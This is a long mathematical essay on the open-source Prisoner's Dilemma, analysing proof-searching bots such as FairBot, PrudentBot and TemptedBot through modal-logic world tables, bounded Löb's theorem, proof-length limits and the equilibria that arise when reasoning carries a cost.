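Readers of Slepnev's post suggested less drastic fixes. One was for the bot to ignore a conditional if the shortest proof of it relies on first proving that the bot won't make the move in the if-clause. Slepnev replied that he could defeat any such test by adjusting the proof system to make some proofs longer. Another suggestion was to give the bot a tiny chance of moving at random, so that neither move is ever impossible. Slepnev objected that two copies of the bot would then need correlated random numbers, which he considered unrealistic in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

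### What the rule costs

The chicken rule makes it impossible for FairBot to find the proof of cooperation that it needs.

1. Suppose that PA proves that the chicken bot cooperates with FairBot.
2. Then PA proves that the chicken bot doesn't defect.
3. Step 1 of the chicken bot's program fires, and it defects.
4. PA has proved something false, which is impossible if it is sound. So there is no such proof.
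5. FairBot finds no proof and defects. The chicken bot is unexploitable, so it defects too.

| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken bot against FairBot | D | C | D | D | D |
| FairBot against chicken bot | C | D | D | D | D |

Each gets 1 instead of 2. PrudentBot needs the same proof, so it doesn't cooperate with the chicken bot either. TemptedBot fails with FairBot for a similar reason.

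The chicken bot cooperates with FairBot only in world 1, and only because step 2 fires there. FairBot defects in that world, so PA proves "if the chicken bot cooperates with FairBot, it gets 0". This proof isn't empty, because PA can't rule out world 1. So although the rule removes misleading conditionals that are empty, it introduces one that is misleading about what cooperation is worth, since a bot that *provably* cooperated would get 2.

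The chicken bot does better with opponents that also defect at world 0. For example, it reaches mutual cooperation with TemptedBot. A reader asked Slepnev about an opponent that cooperates if and only if PA proves that the two moves match. Slepnev gave an eight-step argument that the opponent would defect and his own agent would break down, but withdrew it when the reader found a gap. The world tables show mutual defection if that opponent has no chicken rule, and mutual cooperation if it has one and checks the moves in the same order.

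The order of the two checks matters even between two chicken bots, for example when one author puts the check on defecting first and the other puts the check on cooperating first.

| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken bot that checks defecting first | D | C | D | D | D |
| Chicken bot that checks cooperating first | C | D | D | D | D |

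Two bots that use different orders defect against each other. In worlds 0 and 1 one of them always exploits the other, so each proves that cooperating earns 0. Either order works against a copy, but two people who write the bot independently have to choose the same order, which neither has any reason to think about. This is a milder form of CliqueBot's problem.

### The order of search

Without the chicken rule, the outcome depends on which payoffs the bot tries first. Slepnev's 2011 post describes how a search of unlimited length may stop at a "silly" proof before it reaches the serious one. Benson-Tilsen works out exactly when this happens in problems where the payoff depends only on the move.

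The bot has a list of payoffs to try for each move, and records the first one it can prove. Benson-Tilsen first shows that the bot always records either the true payoff or the first payoff on the list. If it records a false payoff, PA has proved that the bot won't make the move. Every payoff for that move is then provable, so the bot records the first one it tries.

By the main theorem, the bot's choice depends only on the true payoffs and the payoff it tries first for each move. With two moves and no ties, **the bot makes the worse move exactly when the payoff it tries first for the better move is lower than both the worse move's true payoff and the payoff it tries first for the worse move**. In the example with 5 and 10, the bot tries 0 first for the better move, and the other two payoffs are both 5.

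The bot is therefore certain to find the best move, whatever the true payoffs are, only if it tries the highest possible payoff first for every move. This amounts to playing chicken, because if PA proved that the bot wouldn't make some move, the bot would record the highest possible payoff for it and would then make a move that PA had ruled out. The simplest program in *From halting oracles to modal logic* works this way. It first looks for a proof that some move earns 10 and, if it finds one, makes that move without any separate check.

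FairBot falls outside the theorem because it responds to what PA can prove about a bot, not just to the bot's move. The world tables cover it too. In each row below, the bot defects if it has no proof for one of the moves.

| Order of search | Score against own copy | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest payoff first, ties go to defecting | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
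| Lowest payoff first, ties go to cooperating | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Highest payoff first | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Any order, with the chicken rule | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| For cooperating, 2 first; for defecting, 0 first; ties go to defecting | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A bot that starts from the lowest payoff does very badly however it breaks ties. If it breaks them in favor of defecting, it provably defects against everybody, just as DefectBot does. If it breaks them in favor of cooperating, it cooperates with DefectBot, because it has a spurious proof that defecting would also earn 0.

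The last row has exactly FairBot's scores. A spurious proof that defecting would earn 0 helps the bot against FairBot, because it makes the bot provably cooperate, and FairBot cooperates in return. Against CooperateBot, the same spurious proof keeps it from defecting and earning 3. By Theorem 4.10 of Barasz and colleagues, no search order can achieve both mutual cooperation with FairBot and the 3 from CooperateBot, because a payoff prover looks only at its own match and so has rank 0.

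The fallback in step 3 also turns out to matter. *From halting oracles to modal logic* restates a later version of Slepnev's agent, designed for problems without an opponent, that doesn't insist on a proof for every move. It collects all the conditionals that PA can prove and makes the move with the highest payoff among them. If there are none, or if two moves tie, the post suggests taking the move that comes first in the numbering. With defecting numbered first, its match against FairBot goes like this:

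| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the fallback against FairBot | D | D | C | C | C |
| FairBot against agent without the fallback | C | D | D | D | D |

The agent cooperates and gets 0. PA can't prove what defecting would earn, since defecting earns 3 at world 0 and 1 at world 1, but it does prove that cooperating earns 0. The agent acts on that conditional because it is the only one on its list. It also gets 0 if cooperating is numbered first. A designer who adapts this agent to the Prisoner's Dilemma should make it defect whenever it lacks a proof for either move, which raises its score against FairBot back to 1.

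## How strong a proof system and how long a search

PA+1 is the weakest system in the tower in which PrudentBot's check works, but a designer could also run the check in PA+2 or higher. The designer must also choose a length limit for every search. Both choices change which opponents the bot cooperates with.

### Raising the check to PA+2

The two-box bot from the comments on *Is there only one FairBot?* cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Against DefectBot, it still plays C at world 1. PrudentBot's check excludes only world 0, so the two-box bot fails it. A check in PA+2 also excludes world 1, so the two-box bot would pass.

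| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot against two-box bot | C | C | D | D | D | D |
| Two-box bot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot with PA+2 check against two-box bot | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Two-box bot against PrudentBot with PA+2 check | C | C | C | C | C | C |

With the stronger check, both bots get 2 instead of 1. The commenter who proposed the two-box bot explains that PrudentBot could cooperate with it only if PA+1 proved its own consistency. The two-box bot would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that PA is inconsistent, and ruling that out amounts to proving that PA+1 is consistent. PA+1 can't prove this, but PA+2 has it as an axiom. The post's author adds that PA+1 therefore can't prove that the two-box bot is unexploitable, although the bot is.

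A FairBot that searches in PA+1 also fails PrudentBot's check but passes the stronger one. A bot with three boxes needs a check in PA+3, one with four boxes needs PA+4, and so on. More conditional cooperators pass as the check's proof system gets stronger, but at each level some still fail.

CooperateBot fails the check at any strength because it cooperates with DefectBot. The stronger check has a small drawback. With the weaker check, PrudentBot exploits a BaitBot that searches in PA+2, because PA+2 can prove that the check fails. When the check itself is in PA+2, proving that it fails takes PA+3. The same BaitBot then finds no proof that PrudentBot defects, so both defect and PrudentBot's score falls from 3 to 1. Few designers would give up the two-box bot's cooperation to keep the higher score against this BaitBot.

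### Opponents that wait

A stronger check doesn't help if the main search, the one for a proof that the opponent cooperates, is too weak. Barasz and colleagues illustrate this with a family of bots called WaitFairBot, one for each whole number K:

WaitFairBot_K(X) ↔ ¬□^(K+1)⊥ ∧ □(¬□^K⊥ → X(WaitFairBot_K))

Here □^K stands for K boxes in a row. The statement □^K⊥ holds at worlds 0 to K−1 and nowhere else. WaitFairBot_K therefore defects at worlds 0 to K. From world K+1 onwards, it cooperates if its opponent has cooperated at every earlier world from K onwards. In terms of proofs, it cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates.

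FairBot and PrudentBot both need a PA proof that their opponent cooperates, so a single D from the opponent at world 0 is enough to make them defect. The table shows the results for K=1.

| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaitFairBot_1 against FairBot | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| FairBot against WaitFairBot_1 | C | D | D | D | D | D |
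| WaitFairBot_1 against FairBot in PA+2 | D | D | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot in PA+2 against WaitFairBot_1 | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| WaitFairBot_1 against its own copy | D | D | D | D | D | D |

PrudentBot's match is the same as FairBot's. A FairBot that searches in PA+2 ignores worlds 0 and 1 and reaches mutual cooperation. In general, a FairBot needs PA+(K+1) to cooperate with WaitFairBot_K.

Barasz and colleagues claim that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K for all sufficiently large K. They left out the proof because it "ballooned this section out of proportion", but a short proof is possible using world tables.

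1. Let M be a modal agent that defects against DefectBot. M's row against DefectBot is D from some world n onwards.
2. Choose any K that is at least n. Up to world K, WaitFairBot_K defects against everybody, just as DefectBot does.
3. M's move at any world depends only on its opponent's moves at lower worlds. At world K, M therefore makes the same move against WaitFairBot_K as against DefectBot, which is D.
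4. WaitFairBot_K cooperates only with opponents that cooperated at world K, so it never cooperates with M.

A designer can't escape this by choosing a better formula. Strengthening the main search to catch a few more WaitFairBots isn't worth it either, since they don't even cooperate with their own copies. The FairBot in PA+2 cooperates with DefectBot at worlds 0, 1 and 2, so it fails the ordinary PrudentBot's check and gets 1 against that bot, where the plain FairBot gets 2. So it is better to keep the main search in PA and strengthen only the check.

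### Löb's theorem for limited searches

Critch and colleagues give their bots a limit of k characters and make them try every string up to that length in alphabetical order. A bot that cooperates by default can be exploited if its limit is very small. CUPOD, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects, scores 0 against DefectBot with a limit of 10, because no proof about DefectBot is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

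FairBot defects by default, so it is unexploitable at every search limit. It is less obvious whether two FairBots with limit k still cooperate. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty, about 95% guessed that both searches would run out and both bots would defect.

For large k they cooperate, by a version of Löb's theorem that Andrew Critch proved in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019). Write □_m P for "there is a proof of P with at most m characters", and let p[k] be a statement about a number k. Critch and colleagues use the theorem in this form:

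**If the proof system proves that □_f(k) p[k] → p[k] for all k above some number, then it proves p[k] for all k above some possibly larger number.**

The function f must be computable and increasing, and for large k it must exceed some fixed positive multiple of the logarithm of k. The proof system must also be able to write out and check a proof with an amount of work proportional to the proof's length. For two FairBots, p[k] is the statement "both cooperate when their limit is k", and f(k) is k.

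The logarithm comes from the length of numbers. A proof about a search of k characters has to mention k, but writing k in binary takes only about log k digits. A search can therefore be more than long enough to find a proof about searches of its own length. The system also needs short proofs about its own proofs, a requirement singled out by Duclaux and colleagues, who formalized a bounded Löb theorem. If a statement has a proof of length ℓ, then the statement that such a proof exists must have a proof of length at most P(ℓ), for some fixed function P, and the system must be able to prove this for all k at once.

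Löb's theorem can be used to prove that FairBot cooperates with its copy. A reader in an early online discussion worried that the same reasoning would also prove defection, but it does not. With a limit on proof length, the statement "if there is a short proof that FairBot defects against its copy, it defects" is provable in PA. If FairBot defects, running it proves the statement. If FairBot cooperates, the statement can be proved by checking every short proof and confirming that none shows defection. But this second proof is far longer than FairBot's limit, and it is different for each limit. The bounded version of Löb's theorem requires one proof that covers all large limits k. FairBot's definition provides such a proof for the corresponding statement about cooperation, but not for the one about defection.

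Critch's paper also has a theorem about bots written by different people. He calls a bot with limit k *G-fair* if it cooperates whenever there is a proof of at most k+G(ℓ) characters that its opponent cooperates. Here ℓ is the length of the opponent's code, and G is an increasing function, so the bot allows longer proofs for longer opponents. If G grows fast enough to cover the extra characters needed to handle proofs about the opponent's code, any two G-fair bots cooperate once both limits are high enough, even if the limits differ.

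A G-fair bot can still be exploited. CooperateBot, for example, is G-fair because it always cooperates. PrudentBot and TemptedBot are not G-fair, because both defect against CooperateBot even though it is easy to prove that CooperateBot cooperates. The theorem therefore doesn't determine what happens when a bot has a sanity check.

### What carries over from unlimited searches

In the 2021 revision of their paper, Barasz and colleagues still say that the bounded analogues of their results have yet to be proved. A year later, Critch and colleagues were unsure whether existing logic was adequate for all of them, but they settled several matches between simpler bots. Two of these bots are CIMCIC, which cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and DIMCID, which defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". The last column of the table below comes from world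 tables. Each pair of moves is in the same order as the names.

| Match | Same large limit for both bots | No limit |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot and its copy | C, C | C, C |
| CUPOD and its copy | D, D | D, D |
| CIMCIC and its copy | C, C | C, C |
| FairBot and CIMCIC | C, C | C, C |
| DIMCID and its copy | D, D | D, D |
| CUPOD and DIMCID | D, D | D, D |
| FairBot and CUPOD | D, C (Duclaux and colleagues) | D, C |
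| CUPOD and CIMCIC | Left open in 2022 | C, D |
| FairBot and DIMCID | Left open in 2022 | D, D |

World tables predict every settled result here, so they are a reasonable first guess for bots with equal limits, but they can be wrong when the limits differ.

None of this determines how large k has to be. *Math for AI safety* lists the necessary overhead as an open problem. A designer could calculate a search budget if explicit constants were known for even one standard proof system. The paper refers to a "repaired" version of Critch's cooperation argument and suggests starting with two specific bots in a weak system and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. A shorter argument for cooperation might lower the threshold. *Modal fixpoint cooperation without Löb's theorem* reports that Payor's rule leads to an argument with about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for one that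 first proves Löb's theorem.

Finding a proof can also take much longer than checking it. A search that lists all strings takes exponential time in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that the bounded theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, so two FairBots could try the proof of their own cooperation first and finish in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that a FairBot with a well-guided search would run on an ordinary home computer.

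### Strength in place of length

Critch and colleagues also left open whether a bounded version of PrudentBot exists, though they thought it might need no new methods. The difficult part is checking that the opponent defects against DefectBot. If the opponent is a FairBot with limit k, PrudentBot must prove that no proof of up to k symbols shows that DefectBot cooperates.

PA+1 can do this with a short proof. Its axioms include the consistency of PA, so a single argument covers every k, and the proof for a particular k is longer only by the digits of k. FairBot can confirm that the check succeeds with a similarly short proof, which leaves room in its own search for the rest of the argument. In outline, the bounded Löb theorem then implies that a bounded PrudentBot and a bounded FairBot cooperate with each other when their search limits are large.

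PA can manage without the extra axiom if the check can be longer. It can't prove its own consistency, but for any particular n it can prove the *finite consistency statement*, which says that no proof of up to n symbols leads to a contradiction. Checking every string of that length is the obvious method, but it makes the proof exponentially long. The logician Pavel Pudlák found much shorter proofs. According to *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017), the shortest proof has length at most polynomial in n for "a large class of natural theories". *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) gives the result for certain theories with finitely many axioms, and mentions a later improvement to a linear bound when the system has one additional rule.

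Pudlák's proofs use a definition of truth that covers only formulas of limited complexity and show that every line of a short proof is true by that definition, so they don't have to go through the strings one by one. Harvey Friedman and Pudlák also proved a lower bound on the length of such proofs. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) states it as n^ε for some positive ε, so the proofs can't be as short as the few digits needed to write n.

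The PA-only bot, which runs both of its searches in PA, never cooperates with FairBot when the searches are unlimited. Pudlák's result partly fixes this. If FairBot's search stops at k symbols and the PA-only bot's check can consider proofs whose length in symbols is up to a suitable polynomial in k, the check succeeds. FairBot doesn't have to read the long proof that the check finds. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) gives a general argument, in a weak system, that each of Pudlák's proofs is correct. FairBot can use this argument to show that the check succeeds, so the two bots can cooperate.

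The table shows how long a proof each system needs to establish that a failed search of k symbols was bound to fail.

| System of the failed search | Proof in PA | Proof in PA+1 | Proof in PA+2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA | Polynomial in k | About log k | About log k |
| PA+1 | Only exponential proofs known | Polynomial in k | About log k |

Pudlák conjectures that the exponential entry can't be improved to a polynomial. A designer who doesn't know the opponent's limit should therefore prefer a stronger check to a longer one, since a check in PA+1 works for an enormous range of limits, while a check in PA fails once the opponent's search is too long for it.

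### TemptedBot with a short first search

TemptedBot first runs a weak search for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and defects if it finds one. Otherwise it runs a stronger search, and cooperates if that finds a proof. If the first search uses PA, the second uses PA+1 and neither has a length limit, TemptedBot never cooperates with FairBot. *Yet More Modal Combat* ends by suggesting that both searches could use PA, with a much higher length limit on the second. Let the limits be w symbols for TemptedBot's first search, s for its second and k for FairBot's.

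1. Suppose that a proof of at most w symbols shows that FairBot cooperates. PA is sound, so FairBot does cooperate, and it must have found a proof that TemptedBot cooperates. But TemptedBot finds the short proof in its first search and defects, which is a contradiction. So there is no such short proof.
2. PA can confirm this by listing every string of at most w symbols and checking that none of them is the proof in question.
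3. If k and s are large enough to hold this list and some further reasoning, both bots can take it as proved that TemptedBot's first search fails. They then cooperate for the same reason as two bounded FairBots.

The unlimited TemptedBot defects because it finds any proof of FairBot's cooperation, however long. Here the proof exists but has more than w symbols, so the first search misses it. The third step is only an outline. One can apply the bounded Löb theorem to the statement "if the first search fails, both bots cooperate", but a full proof would have to track proof lengths and give explicit values for k and s.

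The list is the main practical obstacle. In a two-letter alphabet, there are 2^w strings of exactly w symbols, which is about a million for w=20 and about 10^301 for w=1000. A w of 20 is too small, because the first search must be long enough to find a proof that CooperateBot cooperates with TemptedBot. Duclaux and colleagues count length so that a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and this sentence has to identify both programs, which takes more than 20 binary symbols. If 20 were enough, FairBot would need a proof about a million steps long, and finding it by trying strings in order would take a number of attempts with more than 300,000 digits.

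The designer must also write s compactly, for example as 2^(2w). If the code spelled out such a large limit in binary, the digits alone would take more than w symbols. No sentence about TemptedBot would then fit into its first search, and TemptedBot would cooperate with CooperateBot.

Pudlák's results shorten the proof in one case, when TemptedBot plays its exact copy. Suppose a proof of at most w symbols shows that the copy cooperates. TemptedBot would find it and defect, and PA could verify this. PA would then have proved that the same program both cooperates and defects. The proof of this contradiction would be only polynomially longer than w, and PA can prove that no proof of that length leads to a contradiction, using a number of symbols that is also polynomial in w. If the polynomial were w³, for example, w=1000 would require about a billion symbols instead of 10^301.

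This shortcut doesn't work against FairBot. A short proof of FairBot's cooperation would lead to a contradiction only through the proof that FairBot itself had found, which can have up to k symbols. FairBot would therefore need to prove, in fewer than k symbols, that there is no contradiction of up to about k symbols, and Pudlák's bounds don't guarantee that such a short proof exists. Two independently written TemptedBots have the same problem, unless PA can easily show that they make the same move.

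A much shorter proof might exist, but not one much shorter than w, because then the whole proof of FairBot's cooperation would fit into w symbols and TemptedBot's first search would find it. The shortest possible length is therefore between roughly w and roughly 2^w.

Even when limited to short proofs, TemptedBot's first search would separate opponents by how long a proof of their cooperation has to be, not by whether they cooperate unconditionally. A programmer could add a long calculation before a CooperateBot's final move, so that every proof of its cooperation has more than w symbols. TemptedBot would then cooperate with it and get 2 instead of 3.

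### When a check runs out of time

If a bot's main search ends without a proof, the bot should defect, because it has no assurance that its opponent cooperates. The right default is less clear when the search for a sanity check ends without a proof. PrudentBot defects then too. One participant in the 2026 discussion of Payor's rule objected to this default and preferred SharkBot, whose check makes it defect only if it proves that its opponent is a rock. If the check finds no proof, SharkBot cooperates. Another participant agreed that a bot should exploit its opponent only on the basis of "constructive knowledge", and should not defect merely because it has failed to find something out.

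The payoffs partly support this view. Suppose a fraction q of the opponents that stall the check are conditional cooperators and the rest are rocks like CooperateBot. If the bot defects by default, it gets 1 from the conditional cooperators and 3 from the rocks, averaging 3−2q. If it cooperates by default, and the conditional cooperators can verify this, it gets 2 from everyone. Cooperating is the better default when more than half of these opponents are conditional cooperators.

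But verifying it is difficult. A lenient PrudentBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, unless PA also proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. This bot does badly with unlimited searches.

| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient PrudentBot against CooperateBot | D | D | D | D | D |
| Lenient PrudentBot against FairBot | D | D | D | D | D |
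| FairBot against lenient PrudentBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| Lenient PrudentBot against its own copy | D | D | D | D | D |

The lenient bot has the same problem as SharkBot because it cooperates only if a search fails. PrudentBot cooperates after a search succeeds, and its opponent can check the proof the search found.

A designer can combine the two rules into a bot that cooperates if its main search succeeds and either PrudentBot's check succeeds or the search for cooperation with DefectBot fails. World tables show that this bot still cooperates with FairBot, PrudentBot and a copy of itself, and still exploits CooperateBot. But the extra clause doesn't help against the two-box bot or a FairBot in PA+1, where both matches still end in mutual defection. With limited searches, an opponent could prove that a check stalls by listing every string the check tries, but this is practical only if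 the check is very short.

The opponent may also have a time limit. BudgetBot, from *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, runs its opponent for at most one second and copies the resulting move, or defects if time runs out. BudgetBot is not designed to exploit anyone, but NiceProbeInspector cooperates with it and can still get 0. NiceProbeInspector replaces the slow simulation in BudgetBot's code with the answer C before analysing it, so the analysis never reaches the timeout. In the real match, BudgetBot has to simulate NiceProbeInspector in full, which may take too long. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* notes that the same thing can happen to any bot that has to reach a conclusion with limited resources.

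FairBot would not get 0 from BudgetBot, because before it cooperates it needs a proof of what BudgetBot does, including whether it times out. But a FairBot that spends an hour going through strings will make BudgetBot time out, and both will get 1. A longer search can gain the cooperation of bots that search for proofs but lose that of bots that run simulations. Trying the most likely proofs first reduces this conflict, because FairBot can find a proof sooner and stop searching.

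A commenter suggests replacing clock time with "gas", a fixed number of computation steps for each bot. A bot could pass part of its gas on to any simulation it runs. Each bot's author would then know exactly how much computation the other bot can do, and a proof could take the limit into account. A bot that runs out of gas would still need a default move.

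## What the checks gain and what they cost

PrudentBot's second search can't make it exploitable, so the check can lower its payoff only through lost cooperation. Against an unconditional cooperator, PrudentBot gets the temptation payoff, T, while FairBot gets the payoff from mutual cooperation, R. Against a conditional cooperator that would cooperate with FairBot but defects against PrudentBot, PrudentBot gets the payoff from mutual defection, P, while FairBot gets R.

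Suppose that a share u of all opponents are of the first kind, a share v are of the second, and the two bots score the same against everyone else. PrudentBot then has the higher average exactly when

u(T − R) > v(R − P)

The sucker's payoff doesn't appear because neither bot ever gets it. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, PrudentBot gains 1 on each unconditional cooperator and loses 1 on each conditional cooperator whose cooperation it forfeits, so it scores higher if u is larger than v. This threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. In Filan's interview, each player either takes 1 for himself or gives 3 to the other, which makes the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0. PrudentBot then needs more than two unconditional cooperators for each conditional one it loses. If the temptation payoff were 10 and the rest stayed at 2, 1 and 0, one CooperateBot would make up for eight lost partners.

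Some of the lost partners, such as the two-box bot and a FairBot that searches in PA+1, fail the check. Others pass it but still defect because PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

### A ladder of tit-for-tat bots

A commenter on LaVictoire's 2013 post described a whole family of such opponents under the name PsTitTatBot, short for "pseudo tit-for-tat". Level 0 is CooperateBot. Each higher level N runs its opponent against level N−1 and copies the move that results. To get modal agents, we can replace the run with a proof search:

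Level N cooperates with X ↔ □(X cooperates with level N−1)

Level 1 is then the kindness tester from the section on third parties. The two definitions behave differently only when an opponent cooperates but PA can't prove it. The original then copies the cooperation, while the modal version defects. FairBot and PrudentBot get the same results from both.

FairBot cooperates with level 0, and PA proves it. Level 1 finds that proof and cooperates with FairBot. PA can check this too, so FairBot cooperates with level 1, which satisfies level 2, and so on up the ladder. PrudentBot exploits level 0, and the defection then spreads upwards:

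| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | World 5 | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot against level 0 | C | C | D | D | D | D | D |
| Level 1 against PrudentBot | C | C | C | D | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against level 1 | C | C | C | C | D | D | D |
| Level 2 against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C | C | D | D |

Every level above 0 defects against DefectBot, and PA+1 proves that it does, so these bots pass PrudentBot's check. Strengthening the check therefore wouldn't help. Over levels 0 to 10 the scores are:

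| Bot | Level 0 | Each of levels 1 to 9 | Level 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 22 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| FairBot with an exception for level 10 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 23 |

PrudentBot does no better here than DefectBot. The 2013 comment gives its result as mutual defection "for any N", which is right from level 1 onwards, but at level 0 PrudentBot defects and CooperateBot cooperates.

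Playing the ladder is like playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat, since a bot's move against one level decides what the next level does. A bot gets the best total over eleven levels, 23, by cooperating up to level 9 and defecting against level 10. But if the ladder continues, the bot loses a point at every level from 11 up. The commenter noted that a bot can get cooperation from all sufficiently high levels only by forgoing the best move against some level.

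In Filan's interview, Oesterheld uses a similar ladder as a reason to cooperate with CooperateBot. If the other author picks a level at random, an opponent that looks like CooperateBot may be only the bottom of the ladder, and the higher levels will react to how a bot treats it.

The higher levels have to be likely enough to make defection unprofitable. Suppose the ladder's author starts at level 0 and, at each level, moves up one with probability r and otherwise stops. A bot that starts defecting at some level gains 1 if the author stopped there and loses 1 if the author went higher, so it profits only if r is less than 1/2. A bot that defects at one level and cooperates again at the next gains 1 at the first and loses 2 at the second, which gives the same threshold. If r is at least 1/2, FairBot is a best response to the random ladder. The ladder's author can't get more than 2 against FairBot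 either, so the two form an equilibrium.

### Why no bot is best against everyone

Barasz and colleagues show that no bot can do at least as well as every other bot against every opponent, because for any bot X, somebody can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with everything else.

That opponent singles out one program by its text, but modal agents can cause a similar problem. To get more than 1 from TrollBot, a bot must provably cooperate with DefectBot, which earns it 0 from DefectBot instead of the 1 it would get by defecting, so no bot can get the highest possible score from both.

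Barasz and colleagues state a general result. **If two modal agents X and Y ever make different moves against the same modal agent, then some modal agent cooperates with X and defects against Y.** World tables give a short proof:

1. Let W be a modal agent against which X and Y make different moves. The entries in their tables settle eventually, so for some n, PA+n proves both moves.
2. If X cooperates with W and Y doesn't, let Z be the bot that cooperates exactly when PA+n proves that its opponent cooperates with W. Z then cooperates with X. PA+n proves nothing false, so Z defects against Y.
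3. If it is Y that cooperates with W, let Z look for a proof that its opponent *defects* against W.

The argument also works with X and Y swapped, so there is always another modal agent with the opposite preference. For example, FairBot and PrudentBot differ in how they treat CooperateBot. Level 1 of the ladder rewards FairBot for its treatment of CooperateBot, while a reversed version of level 1, which looks for a proof in PA+2 that its opponent defects against CooperateBot, rewards PrudentBot. The table gives each bot's score.

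| Opponent | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrollBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Level 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Level 1 reversed | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

PrudentBot even exploits the reversed bot, which cooperates with DefectBot and so fails the check.

A weaker standard would require only the right decision in each match, ignoring punishment from third parties. LaVictoire doubts that this works for modal agents either, because of slow opponents like WaitFairBot and mimics that no modal agent can tell from the bots they imitate. Barasz and colleagues leave open whether a useful definition of "optimal" is possible. They say only that PrudentBot is "good enough" among the modal agents one might expect to meet, some of which ignore predictions while others depend on them in a sensible way.

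Those grounds make it easy to dismiss TrollBot but not level 1, because testing whether an opponent cooperates with a cooperator is a natural idea, and a tournament used such a bot as its sample entry.

### When each level of reasoning has a price

So far, searching for proofs has not reduced any bot's payoff. One model subtracts a small amount e from a bot's payoff for each level of reasoning, measured by how deeply boxes are nested in its definition, including the definitions of any third parties it mentions. CooperateBot and DefectBot lose nothing, FairBot loses e and PrudentBot loses 2e. Each row shows one bot's payoff against the bot at the top of each column.

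| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2−e | 1−e | 2−e | 2−e |
| PrudentBot | 3−2e | 1−2e | 2−2e | 2−2e |

Even a tiny penalty for searching for proofs breaks the equilibrium between two FairBots. The best reply to FairBot becomes CooperateBot, which gets the same cooperation without the penalty. The best reply to CooperateBot is DefectBot, and the best reply to DefectBot is another DefectBot. If each author must choose one of the four bots, mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

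Authors who choose at random can do much better. Suppose that both submit CooperateBot with probability c, FairBot with probability f and PrudentBot with probability p, and never DefectBot. Each bot then earns, on average:

- CooperateBot: 2(1 − p), since only PrudentBot exploits it.
- FairBot: 2 − e.
- PrudentBot: 2 + c − 2e, since it gets an extra point from each CooperateBot.

In an equilibrium, all three must earn the same, because otherwise an author would drop the worst of them. Setting the first two equal gives p = e/2, and setting the last two equal gives c = e. FairBot makes up the remaining 1 − 3e/2. All three earn 2 − e, as much as two FairBots would. DefectBot would earn 1 + 2e, which is less than 2 − e if e is below 1/3.

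With e = 0.1, the mixture is 10% CooperateBot, 85% FairBot and 5% PrudentBot. CooperateBot earns 2 × 0.95 = 1.9, and FairBot earns 2 − 0.1 = 1.9. PrudentBot earns 3 against CooperateBot and 2 against the rest, an average of 2.1, and subtracting 0.2 for its reasoning also leaves 1.9. DefectBot would earn 1.2.

PrudentBot is worth the extra work it does here only because some opponents are CooperateBots, and FairBot is worth its own extra work only because PrudentBot punishes CooperateBots. The extra points PrudentBot gets from CooperateBots make up for its work, so there is no need for another bot to punish FairBot for not punishing CooperateBot, then another to punish bots that fail to do that, and so on.

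No other modal agent can invade this mixture. Only CooperateBot and DefectBot have no penalty. A bot with a penalty of 2e or more can't beat PrudentBot, which already gets the best possible result against all three. FairBot is too common for any bot to profit by giving up its cooperation, so a bot with a penalty of e could earn more than FairBot only by cooperating with FairBot and defecting against CooperateBot.

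World tables show that this is impossible without nested boxes. A bot that pays e can consider only how its opponent treats it, CooperateBot and DefectBot. If it reaches mutual cooperation with FairBot, FairBot's moves in those matches are all C at world 0, just like CooperateBot's. The bot must therefore make the same move against both at world 1. It cooperates with FairBot there, so it also cooperates with CooperateBot. CooperateBot's moves never change, and without nested boxes the bot's reply can't change after world 1 either.

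The model also has two bad equilibria, in which everyone earns 1. In one, both authors submit DefectBot. In the other, they submit DefectBot with probability 1 − e and FairBot with probability e. The model's inventor counted three equilibria among the four bots, but that count is correct only for e below 1/4. A reader found another for e between 1/4 and 1/3, in which all four bots appear and everyone earns 1 + 2e.

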